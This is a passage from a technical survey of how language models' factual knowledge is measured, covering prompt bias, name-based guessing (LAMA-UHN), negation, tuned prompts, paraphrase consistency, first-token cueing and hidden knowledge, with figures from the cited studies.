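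Prompt bias also complicates the search for better templates. Cao and colleagues compared the handwritten templates with templates that other researchers had collected from text or generated automatically. The new templates raised P@1 from 30.4% to about 40%, but their predictions without a subject were also closer to the distribution of answers in LAMA. For the relation between a person and the place where they worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.0% and "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second template asks about a different relation, so its higher score is hardly evidence that BERT had learned where these people worked.

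Not every such gain is suspect. For citizenship, the handwritten template "x is y citizen" scored 0%, and its replacement, "x returned to y", scored 43.6%. Veseli and colleagues note that a model may complete "Albert Einstein is a ___ citizen" with "local", which is good English but not a country. The handwritten template was bad, and almost any replacement that called for a country would have helped.

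Solved examples in the prompt seem to help for the same reason. In tests by Cao and colleagues, adding ten examples raised BERT-large's P@1 from 30.4% to 36.2%. But the rank of the correct answer among candidates of the same type (cities among cities, for example) improved for only 33% of the facts, worsened for 31% and stayed the same for the rest. The examples made BERT better at producing the right type of answer, but not at picking the correct answer within that type.

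### Names that give away the answer

Changing the subject changes the answer in many cases, but the model may be using only the subject's name. For example, it could guess that the London Jazz Festival takes place in London without having learned anything about the festival.

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives examples of BERT-base's predictions for the native languages of French-speaking actors. The model correctly predicted French for Jean Marais, but it predicted Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, who has an Italian-sounding surname. It predicted Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. Given the four wrong answers, the correct one for Marais is weak evidence that BERT had learned anything about him.

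To find out how much such guesses contribute to the score, Poerner and colleagues made LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), a version of LAMA's Google-RE and T-REx facts that leaves out the easy names. They applied two filters:

- The first deletes a fact if the answer appears in the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". It removed 12% of all the facts, and 81% of those about manufacturers.
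- The second applies to seven relations about people, such as native language and place of birth. It takes each part of the person's name and asks BERT to complete a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the correct answer is among the top three for any part of the name, the filter deletes the fact. It removed 58% of the facts about native languages.

BERT-base's P@1 fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. BERT-large fell from 30.6% to 23.0%.

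A lower score after filtering doesn't by itself prove that BERT had guessed, because the remaining facts might be harder for other reasons. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received a vector representing the person or thing instead of the name. Its score barely changed (29.1% before filtering and 28.2% after), so the remaining facts were not much harder for a model that couldn't use names.

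Sun, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *CoLAKE*, reported results for several models separately on the two parts of LAMA. All figures are P@1 in %:

| Model | T-REx | T-REx, filtered | Google-RE | Google-RE, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.5 | 23.3 | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 24.7 | 17.0 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| CoLAKE | 28.8 | 20.4 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| K-Adapter | 29.1 | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

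Scores also fell for CoLAKE and K-Adapter, which are versions of RoBERTa with extra training on database facts. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists six models of this kind whose scores on T-REx fell by 6 to 9 points.

LAMA-UHN is also an imperfect measure of learned facts. Its second filter relies on BERT's associations, so it can miss names from which another model could guess the answer. It also deletes facts that BERT may have learned. A model's training data may have stated many times that Marais spoke French, but a correct completion can't show that the model learned this if his name alone would have produced the same answer.

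### Negated prompts

A fact also includes a relation, which a model may ignore if it has learned only that two names belong together. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested this by inserting "not" into LAMA's templates. BERT-large's top token was "fly" after both "Birds can" (with a probability of about 0.61) and "Birds cannot" (about 0.74).

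On T-REx, adding "not" to the prompt left BERT-large's top token unchanged for 45% of the facts in many-to-one relations and 54% in many-to-many relations. For one of the ELMo models, the figures were 89% and 81%. For most types of fact, adding "not" also changed the ranking of the candidates less than replacing the subject did.

This is good evidence that BERT often ignored the word "not", but weaker evidence that it hadn't learned the facts. A person who misheard "cannot" as "can" would also answer "fly", while still knowing that birds fly. Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial sentences, half of them negated. It memorized sentences of both kinds but failed to infer new ones, such as that a thing is not bad if it is good. After further training to classify sentences as true or false, it classified every test sentence correctly. The difficulty seems to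 have been with negation, which training on ordinary text did little to reward learning.

Their other test measures more directly how firmly a model holds a fact. They put a wrong answer in front of prompts that BERT-large had completed correctly, as in "Kiev? Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___", and BERT-large changed its answer from Moscow to Kiev. When the inserted word was one of the model's own high-ranking wrong answers, BERT-large got about 60% of the many-to-one facts in T-REx wrong. Random words such as "Dinosaurs?" made it fail on only 22%. Many of its correct completions were therefore easy to overturn, although this too could be a weakness in handling odd prompts.

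### Controls

Each of these explanations predicts what will happen if a researcher changes one part of the test:

| Possible explanation | Change to the test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is common for the relation | Use every object equally often | P@1 falls close to the score of a constant answer |
| The template favors the answer | Remove the subject or swap in another | The target keeps most of its probability |
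| The name suggests the answer | Invent a similar name | The invented name gets the same answer |
| The subject and object merely occur together | Keep the subject and change the relation | The same object stays on top even where it is wrong |

BEAR, the test by Wiland and colleagues, includes the first control because its answer lists are balanced. Llama-2-13B scored far above chance on it, so common answers can't explain that model's results.

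The second control needs some care with left-to-right models because they have no mask token to replace the subject. A researcher can use a neutral phrase, such as "The building is in downtown", or average the predictions over many other subjects. The average is probably safer, since any single phrase has its own associations.

Both the second and third controls give a probability to subtract from. If $s$ is the subject, $r$ the template and $t$ the target token, the gain over the subject-free prediction is

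$$G = \log p(t \mid s, r) - \log p(t \mid r)$$

This is the same formula that Holtzman and colleagues used to choose between answers. Here it measures how much the subject contributes to one answer. With an invented name $s'$, the gain splits into two parts:

$$G = \underbrace{\log \frac{p(t \mid s', r)}{p(t \mid r)}}_{\text{from the kind of name}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p(t \mid s, r)}{p(t \mid s', r)}}_{\text{from this particular subject}}$$

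Suppose a model more capable than BERT correctly completes "The native language of [X] is" for three people with the invented names Martin Allen, Luc Perrin and Daniel Bertaldi.

| Subject | Target | No subject | Invented name | Real subject | Gain | From the kind of name | From this subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Adams | English | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Jean Marais | French | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 2.08 | 1.95 | 0.13 |
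| Daniel Ceccaldi | French | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.79 | −0.69 | 2.48 |

If the target ranks first each time, all three completions get the same P@1. Marais's completion has the highest target probability and the largest total gain, but Ceccaldi's is the best evidence of a learned fact because his name is misleading. The name made French half as probable as it was without a subject, and something specific to him then made it 12 times more probable.

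The gain can be small even when the model has learned the fact, if the fact is easy to guess. For Marais, the value in the last column can't exceed log(1/0.70), or 0.36, because a probability can't exceed 1. The gain is therefore most informative for facts that are hard to guess. It also depends on the invented name, so a researcher should average over several names and check that none belongs to a real person the model might have read about.

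Even if the particular subject produces a large gain, the fourth explanation is still possible. A model that associates Ceccaldi with France might answer "French" to any question about a language, so the researcher still has to vary the relation.

### Is a good guess also knowledge?

One reply is that guessing well from a name also takes knowledge. A model has to learn from its training text that Marais is a French name and that people with French names usually speak French, both of which are true.

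Veseli and colleagues' results support this reply. Their raters accepted most of BERT's confident predictions about people's native languages and citizenship, although only 16% and 8% of the subjects, respectively, had an English Wikipedia article, so BERT had probably read little or nothing about most of them. BERT also correctly placed the headquarters of "Universal de Televisión Peru" in Lima. Its predictions were much worse for manufacturers, which are harder to guess from a product's name.

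The success rate for people may overstate what the model has learned, however. The raters found evidence for 48% of the predictions about native languages and judged another 34% merely plausible. A rater who finds "Italian" plausible because the name sounds Italian is making the same guess as the model.

More importantly, accepting the reply means giving up the second premise. The reply supports the claim that the model has learned something useful about names and languages, but not the claim that it has learned this fact about this person. The difference may not matter for filling gaps in a database, as long as the answers are right. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to correct a fact in the model or find where the model stores it, since the fact may not be stored at all. The PrISM datasets, for example, separate completions that seem to be recalled from those that seem to be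 guessed.

### How often the fact appears in training text

If a model answers from what it learned about a subject in training, it should be more accurate on facts that appear more often in its training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues tested this with quiz questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000.

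Two of the study's checks make it unlikely that the rarer questions were simply harder. People with access to the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. When a question's subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents mentioning only one of them no longer predicted accuracy.

Another of their experiments comes closest to testing the second premise. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after deleting every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of certain questions, which was about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many such documents. It could still use common answers and helpful names, so the difference must come largely from the deleted text. The experiment doesn't show that the model needed sentences stating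 the fact, though. In a sample of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% had some relevant information.

Researchers need a substitute for these counts when a model's training text is secret. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. Its dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 relations. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 16% and the much larger GPT-3 (davinci-003) scored 19%, so the extra size helped mainly with popular subjects.

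In PopQA, models' accuracy on the directors of films rose clearly with popularity. Their accuracy on the country of a place or thing was high and unrelated to popularity, which suggests that they guessed from the name. Plotting accuracy against popularity for each relation is therefore a simple way to check for guessing before treating correct completions as recalled facts.

Newer studies mostly find the same dependence on frequency:

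- Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on over 8,900 scholarly references. Model size and how common the topic is in training text together explained 60% of the variation in recall among 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within single families.
- *NanoKnow* (2026) examines nanochat, a small model with public training data. Its accuracy without documents to consult more than doubled between questions whose answers were rare in that data and those whose answers were frequent.
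- *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the frequency of a person or thing from that of the particular name in the question. In Pythia-12B, accuracy rose with both, but more strongly with the first. This suggests that what the model learns under one name carries over, at least partly, to others.

The effect varies across current models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divides subjects into three popularity groups by how many statements Wikidata has about them. GPT-5.4 recalled a 0.34 share of the reference facts for the least popular group and 0.47 for the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2's share rose from 0.35 to 0.47, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed at about 0.09. GPT-5.4's answers were less often correct for popular subjects (62% against 69%), so it seems to have recalled more partly by giving more answers.

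A subject's popularity may affect both what a model stores and whether it can produce what it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of 13 models, identifies two cases in which a model has encoded a fact but fails to produce it, one of which is when the subject is obscure. If so, a low score on an obscure subject would not mean that the model never learned the fact.

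## Whether a low-ranked answer shows that the fact is missing

A low-ranked answer doesn't necessarily show that the model hasn't learned the fact, because the ranking also depends on the prompt. Rodmarton is a village in south-west England, but BERT-large's two most probable tokens for "Rodmarton is a ___" were "farmer" (3.9%) and "businessman" (2.5%). When Adolphs and colleagues put the example "M.S.I. Airport is a airport" in front of the prompt, the top tokens became "town" (16.9%) and "village" (14.7%). With "Nantmor is a village" as the example instead, the probability of "village" rose to 75.5%.

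Adolphs and colleagues regard this as proof that BERT knew the fact and that the template had failed to bring it out. The Nantmor example is poor evidence for that, because it contains the answer. The airport example is better, although once it has shown that the answer is a kind of place, a model could guess "village" from a name ending in "-ton". Either way, we learn very little from the original prompt, because it didn't make clear that the question was about a place. A low rank is evidence that a fact is missing only if the model would have ranked the answer higher had it learned the fact, and that depends on the prompt as well as the model.

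### Trying other wordings

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tested how much a single handwritten template misses. To produce new templates for the 41 T-REx relations, they found Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words that connect them. They also translated existing templates into German and back, which gives paraphrases such as "x has a common border with y" for "x shares a border with y". They then used a separate set of facts to choose the best template for each relation, or to learn how much weight to give each template when combining the predictions from different templates.

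| Method | BERT-base P@1 | BERT-large P@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten template | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single template for each relation | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Weighted combination of templates | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Correct with at least one template | 52.6% | 56.1% |

Some of the changes that raised accuracy replaced only one word. Changing "plays in y position" to "plays at y position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points, and changing "was created in" to "was made in" raised it by 10.8 points on another. It seems unlikely that BERT lacked all the facts it failed to recall with the original wording.

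The largest gain listed was for religion, where "x who converted to y" beat the handwritten template, "x is affiliated with the y religion", by 60 points. Adolphs and colleagues noticed that this was because the handwritten template calls for an adjective, such as "Islamic", but the recorded answers are nouns, such as "Islam", so a model that completed the template grammatically would score zero.

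The correct token can rise in rank without becoming more probable. For "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT gave "Intel" a probability of about 0.35 and "Microsoft", the correct answer, 0.11. For "DirectX is created by ___", "Microsoft" was still at 0.11 but ranked first because "Intel" fell to 0.10. A researcher who looked only at the top token would think that the second wording had improved recall of the fact, when it had mainly lowered the probability of a wrong answer.

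The last row of the table is the easiest to inflate, although it looks like the best estimate of what BERT had learned. Because of prompt bias, trying about 40 templates gives the model many chances to be right by accident. Jiang and colleagues also calculated accuracy for each object separately and averaged over the objects, which gives common answers less weight. (Always giving the most common answer scores 22.0% by the usual method and 2.2% by this one.) By this measure, the weighted combination raised BERT-base's score from 22.8% to 26.6%, a gain of 3.8 points compared with 8.5 by the usual method. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from templates that suit the common answers, as Cao and colleagues later found.

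The best wording also varies between datasets. The solved examples that helped BERT-large so much on T-REx lowered its P@1 on Google-RE from 10.5% to 7.4%. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that BERT was guessing birthplaces and places of death from people's names, and that the examples interfered with those guesses.

### Agreement between paraphrases

If a model has reliably stored a fact, it should give the same answer when the prompt is reworded. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested this with ParaRel, a benchmark of 328 templates for 38 relations, written or checked by experts. For the 31 relations in which each subject has only one correct object, they restricted the model to a list of possible answers and compared its top answers for every pair of templates.

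A relation with $n$ templates has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If a model answers "Showtime" to three of four templates about a television series and "HBO" to the fourth, the answers match in three of the six pairs, so its consistency on that fact is 50%. This makes the measure fairly strict. It doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so a model that always gives the most common answer scores 100%.

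BERT-large's consistency was 61.1%, the highest of the seven models tested. It varied a lot between relations, with 92% for capitals but only 44% for the owners of things. Even when two templates used the same words and the same syntactic link between subject and object, differing only in things like tense or word order, the answers agreed just 78.7% of the time.

These results make it difficult to say how many of the facts BERT-large had learned. It got 48.1% right with LAMA's original templates. The figure falls to 29.5% if a fact counts only when every template gives the correct answer, and rises to 65.7% if one correct template is enough.

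Elazar and colleagues argue that the remaining third or so of the facts are probably not stored in the model, because none of the templates, which average 8.63 per relation, brings them out. Failure on every template is much better evidence than failure on one, but the templates are not independent attempts. Many share words, and some are odd for the subject. BERT-large correctly answered "Amsterdam" to "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___", but "Madagascar" to "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___". People usually write "native to Madagascar" about plants and animals, so the second answer may reflect the phrase more than what the model stores about Pauw.

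Elazar and colleagues' attempt to make BERT-base more consistent suggests that the model already contained some of the facts it seemed to lack. They trained it further on three relations, including the original language of a film, with a penalty for giving different predictions to paraphrases. On 25 other relations, the share of facts it got right with every template rose from 27.3% to 33.2%, and accuracy with the original templates rose from 45.6% to 47.4%. Training on the languages of films can hardly have taught BERT where people were born, but it could have taught BERT what sort of answer the templates require. A version trained without the penalty also improved, to 30.9% and 46.9%.

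*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes a translation of ParaRel into 45 languages and reports that models are much less consistent in them than in English. But people reviewed the machine translations for only 11 of the languages, so ungrammatical templates may explain some of the disagreement. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which revises the English benchmark, keeps the restricted answer lists, and agreement would probably be even lower without them.

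### Tuned prompts

A researcher can have a program search for better templates instead of writing them by hand. AutoPrompt (Shin et al., 2020) tries different tokens and keeps those that make the correct objects more probable on about 1,000 training facts per relation. The resulting prompts are rarely readable. For example, the prompt for citizenship puts "badminton pieces internationally representing" before the gap.

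Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went a step further and gave up on words. A language model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) before processing it. Their method, OptiPrompt, puts a few adjustable vectors around the subject and the gap, leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and adjusts the vectors to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D_r}\log p(o \mid s, r)$$

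where $D_r$ is the set of training facts for relation $r$. This is the average surprisal of the correct objects. BERT-base's P@1 on T-REx rose from 31.1% with the handwritten templates to 42.2% with AutoPrompt and 48.6% with OptiPrompt.

The prompts may have picked up some answers from the training facts instead of drawing them out of BERT, even though none of those facts appear in the test. Zhong and colleagues found that many of the test facts can be predicted from the training facts. A simple classifier that had seen only the training facts, and associated words in subjects' names with objects, got 24.6% of the test facts right. It had learned, for example, that organizations with "football" in their names tend to be members of FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

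They ran the same search on a BERT with random parameters to find out whether a tuned prompt could pick up such patterns too. This network has never been trained on any text, so it contains no facts. AutoPrompt's prompts produced no correct answers. OptiPrompt still found prompts that produced some, mostly by making the network output the relation's most common object. AutoPrompt's failure here doesn't show that it avoids such patterns on a trained BERT, which is easier to steer towards a particular answer. Its prompt for the position a person held, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", makes the trained BERT answer "bishop" for every subject in the test.

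Zhong and colleagues then split the test facts into easy and hard ones. A fact is easy if at least one of three models could predict it after learning from the training facts: the simple classifier, a BERT with all its parameters randomized, or a BERT with only its token vectors randomized. Easy facts make up 31% of the total.

| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
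| Jiang and colleagues' best | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Nearly all of AutoPrompt's gain over the handwritten templates was on the easy facts. OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points on those but also 8.7 on the hard ones, which is reasonable evidence that the handwritten templates had missed some facts the model had stored. It isn't conclusive because, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, the hard facts might be predictable from the training facts in a way their three models missed. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, also leaves open whether tuned prompts leak new knowledge into the model.

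Tuning the prompt can also hide facts. With the handwritten template, BERT correctly located Snowdon in "Wales", although the test's expected answer was "Europe". With prompts tuned by AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, it answered "Antarctica", the most common continent in the data. On capitals, the handwritten templates scored 68.0%, while OptiPrompt scored at most 60.7%.

### What is left of the lower bound

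The claim that a score is a lower bound on what a model knows takes account of the facts that a prompt misses, but not of the guesses that it rewards. Let $K$ be the share of the tested facts that the model has learned, $M$ the share that it has learned but fails to produce, and $G$ the share that it gets right without having learned them. The score is then

$$S = K - M + G$$

so $K$ is at least $S$ only if $M$ is at least as large as $G$. That is a fairly safe assumption for capitals, where always giving the same answer scores 1.8%. It is much less safe for continents, where "Antarctica" scores 72%.

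The claim holds in a weaker form. A score is a lower bound on the share of facts that some prompt can get the model to complete correctly. That may be enough for someone who wants to use the answers. To draw a conclusion about learned facts, one has to subtract an estimate of $G$, which gives $S - G$ as a lower bound on $K$. No score of this kind gives an upper bound on $K$, because $M$ could be large.

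A better prompt should reduce $M$, but the methods above can also raise $G$. Counting a fact as known if any of 40 templates works gives the model 40 guesses, and tuning gives it the distribution of answers. A higher score therefore doesn't show whether $M$ fell or $G$ rose.

### Supplying the first token

The experiments described so far used masked models from before 2021. Sok and colleagues used a different method on 16 open instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters. They first asked each model a trivia question and let it answer by greedy decoding. Then they asked again, but put the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's response and let the model continue. They call this First-Token Cueing, because hearing the first sound of a word can often help people recall it when it is on the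 tip of their tongue.

If the answer is only one token long, the cue reveals all of it. The main results therefore exclude these questions, which make up about a tenth of the three English datasets.

The cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of the errors, depending on the model. For 13 of the 16 models it corrected between 40% and 50%, and the other three were the weakest models. Llama-3.1 8B got 4,628 of 12,253 questions wrong, and the cue corrected 46.3% of these errors. The 70-billion-parameter version made 3,058 errors, and the cue corrected almost the same share, 46.7%. The cue also made some correct answers wrong (5.5% and 4.2% for these two models).

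Merely starting the response for the model doesn't produce this effect. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average. In tests on Llama-3.1, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points, and the neutral opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed it by less than 1 point.

Sok and colleagues also recorded where the correct first token had ranked before they supplied it. This tests the inference from low rank to ignorance directly:

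| Rank of the correct first token | Corrected by the cue | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 2 to 5 | 65.5% | 21.6% |
| 6 to 50 | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Beyond 1,000 | 30.3% | 13.6% |

In the first row, the model had already started correctly and gone wrong later, so the cue should change nothing. The 5.5% is presumably due to small differences between runs. In the other rows, recovery is less likely when the rank is worse, so rank does help indicate whether a model can produce the answer. But a poor rank is weak evidence that the fact is missing, since the cue corrected almost a third of the errors even where more than 1,000 tokens had ranked above the correct one. These figures may be slightly inflated, because Sok and colleagues don't say that they excluded one-token answers from this breakdown, and its weighted average of about 44% is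 a little above the 16 models' average of 41% in the main results.

The model's uncertainty at the first token also helps to predict whether the answer will be right. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the distribution,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is the average surprisal of a token sampled from it. In the four-token Space Needle example it is 0.56 with natural logarithms, compared with 1.39 if all four tokens were equally probable.

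Sok and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well first-token entropy separates correct answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A useless measure would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Suppose two correct answers have entropies of 0.3 and 0.9, and three wrong answers have 0.7, 1.5 and 2.0. The correct answer has the lower entropy in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

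For the 16 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 for the smallest Gemma to 0.83 for Llama-3.1 70B. For Llama-3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the first token's entropy predicted correctness nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, while the entropy of the second and third tokens was a much worse predictor. So whether the answer is right seems to be decided mostly at the first token. But high entropy could mean either that the model lacks the fact or that it gives similar probabilities to competing answers.

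### How much does the cue give away?

Sok and colleagues raise the objection that the first token is a hint. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing anything about those Games. The hint is also largest when the model gave the first token a low probability, which is when recovery is most surprising. A token that ranks below 1,000 others has a probability under 0.001, so supplying it gives the model at least about 10 bits of information.

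To separate the effect of the hint from what the model had learned, they paired questions of the same type, such as two about places or two about people. They used only questions where none of the model's likely first tokens could begin the correct answer. They ran each question once with its own correct first token and once with its partner's. In the Olympics example, that would mean comparing the first token of "Paris" with the first token of "London". They chose the pairs so that the model had given the two first tokens similar probabilities.

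Both cues made the model abandon its original answer about equally often. Llama-3.1 8B changed its answer on 74% of questions after the correct start and 78% after the wrong one. But the models usually continued the correct start with more confidence (lower average entropy) than the wrong one. This happened on 66.7% of questions for Llama-3.1 8B, 65.0% for Llama-3.1 70B, 64.2% for Qwen-2.5 7B and 60.0% for Gemma-3 12B, compared with 50% expected by chance.

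So the hint can't explain everything, and the models have some information that favors the right answer even when their own first choices exclude it. But the preference is modest. If Llama-3.1 8B always favored the correct start on questions where it had such information, and favored it half the time on the rest, a rate of 66.7% would mean that it had the information for about a third of the questions. For Gemma-3 12B, the share would be a fifth.

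A model may also recognize the answer in this sense without knowing the fact. "Person" is a broad type, and a model might continue a French name more confidently than a Korean one when the question is about French politics. Using narrower types only slightly reduced the share of pairs in which the correct start had the advantage in Llama-3.1 8B, from 72.2% to 68.8%. Even then, the model could merely be associating the words of the question with the answer, as it could when it completes a fact correctly.

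Recognizing a correct start is also much easier than finding one. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B begin its answer with each of the 26 letters and 10 digits in turn. For 64.2% of questions, at least one of the 36 answers was correct, but choosing among them by the model's own probabilities raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. When the model had originally started with the wrong character, it continued the right character more confidently than most of the others, but more confidently than its original choice on only 39.9% of questions.

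### Hidden knowledge

Researchers call facts that a model has encoded but doesn't produce "hidden knowledge." *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to measure it. As Sok and colleagues describe it, the method counts how often the model scores a correct answer to a question above an incorrect one. For a single question, this equals the AUROC. *Inside-Out* also found correct answers that a model scored highest but did not generate, even over many samples.

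Scoring compares a few answers that somebody has already written, while generating requires the model to find the answer among everything it could write. The 36-character experiment shows the same gap between the two tasks.

Calderon and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the main limit on frontier models' factual accuracy is recall rather than encoding. Under one of their criteria, they count a fact as encoded if a model fails the question when it answers directly but gets it right in at least one of 16 attempts with step-by-step reasoning.

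Sok and colleagues applied this criterion to the errors in their own study:

| Model | Reasoning finds the answer | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Yes | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | No | 40.7% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Yes | 47.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | No | 52.8% | 33.8% |

The cue works about twice as well on the errors that reasoning can also correct. Since reasoning gets no hint from the researcher, this supports the view that many of the corrected errors were failures of recall. But a model that guessed correctly in 5% of its attempts would have a 56% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts, and would then be counted as having encoded the fact. Questions with few plausible answers are easier to guess both from a first token and in 16 attempts, which could explain some of the overlap between the errors corrected by the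 cue and those corrected by reasoning.

Other researchers look for hidden knowledge in the model's internal states. They train a probe, usually a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from those states, and compare its accuracy with the model's. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) reports this comparison for Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe was more accurate than the model by 19.6 points for Llama and 21.3 for Qwen. On five tests of knowledge, including exam questions in science and the humanities, the difference was between −0.6 and 3.4 points, and in most cases close to zero.

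This need not contradict Calderon and colleagues, because a multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among the options. The model only has to recognize it, so a failure to find the answer can't lower the score. If most hidden knowledge consists of answers that a model recognizes but can't find, a multiple-choice test should reveal very little of it.

Probes are open to the same doubt as tuned prompts because they also learn from correct answers. Park and colleagues used one test of social bias in which "undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions. Llama gave that answer in 13% to 27% of cases, and the probe gave it in 38% to 51%. The probe could have learned from its training examples that "undetermined" is often correct. If so, its higher score would be weak evidence of what Llama had encoded.

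The facts most likely to be missing are those that several methods fail to recover. In Sok and colleagues' figures, about 30% of Llama-3.1 8B's errors and 35% of the 70B model's were corrected by neither the cue nor reasoning. Some of these errors will be due to the judge model rejecting a correct answer or to the recorded answer being wrong. For the rest, a missing fact is a plausible explanation, and the evidence for it is much stronger than the answer's rank after a single prompt.

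## Completion probabilities and the answers chat models give

Most people ask questions of instruction-tuned models, so it matters whether completion scores predict the answers those models give. Bondielli and colleagues tested this on 95 open-weight models, both base and instruction-tuned, with about 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. They gave every model 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets, with about five options per question, and presented each question in two forms.

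### Ranking statements and answering questions

In one form, the model never saw a question. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had turned each option into a statement, such as "The type of water formation formed by clouds is ..." followed by the option. The tested model processed each statement separately, and the researchers took the statement with the lowest perplexity as its choice. Perplexity is the average surprisal of a text's tokens, put back on an ordinary scale. If the $N$ tokens have surprisals $S_1, \dots, S_N$ (in natural logarithms), then

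$$\text{PPL} = e^{(S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_N)/N}$$

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10.

In the other form, the prompt contained the question with all its lettered options and asked for the letter of the correct one. Base models got an unfinished sentence to complete instead of a direct question. The model answered by greedy decoding.

Accuracy from ranking statements improved slowly with model size, stayed within a fairly narrow range, and changed little with instruction tuning. Prompted accuracy rose steeply with size. Small models often did worse when prompted than when ranking statements, but large ones did much better, and prompting overtook ranking at a smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in base models. The pattern was similar on all ten datasets. A score from ranking statements is therefore a poor guide to how well a large chat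 model will answer multiple-choice questions.

Bondielli and colleagues tested 51 models to see whether accuracy measured from probabilities always improves slowly with model size. They left the question and all the options in the prompt and computed the perplexity of each option as a continuation. Accuracy then rose with size about as steeply as prompted accuracy did, with no significant difference between the slopes (p = 0.58). So the slow improvement comes from scoring isolated statements, not from using probabilities. The control adds the question and the list of options together, so the results don't establish which matters more.

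### Format or wording?

Bondielli and colleagues favor the explanation that answering a prompt requires an additional skill. On this view, a model's probabilities already contain weak preferences for the right answers, and instruction tuning mainly teaches the model to turn those preferences into a definite choice in the requested format. This fits the results for the small models, which often rank the correct statement first but fail to give the correct letter.

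It fits the large models less well, because skill at producing a letter can't tell a model which letter is right. If a model answers many questions correctly but ranks the statements for them wrongly, its parameters must contain useful information that the statement scores miss. (Not all of this is recall, since a model that sees the options can also rule some out.)

The alternative explanation is that differences in wording outweigh the differences in truth. Like other averages per token, perplexity can also favor a long answer whose later tokens are easy to predict over a short one that the model is more likely to write. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that total log-probabilities instead favor shorter texts.

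Bondielli and colleagues found that a model's two best statements usually had almost equal perplexities, and they describe the underlying preferences as diffuse. But perplexity averages over all the tokens in a statement, which would produce small gaps anyway. If two 20-token statements differ only in their last token, and one last token is twice as probable as the other, their perplexities differ by only 3.5%.

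Bondielli and colleagues checked the statements for a sample of 900 questions. Two judge models found that 99% of the statements kept the original meaning, and one judge found that the statements for a question followed the same sentence pattern 95% of the time. Badly written statements are therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the checks don't remove surface-form competition or the effect of rare names, and they leave corrections for these to later work. Both explanations are probably partly right, with format mattering more for small models and wording more for large ones.

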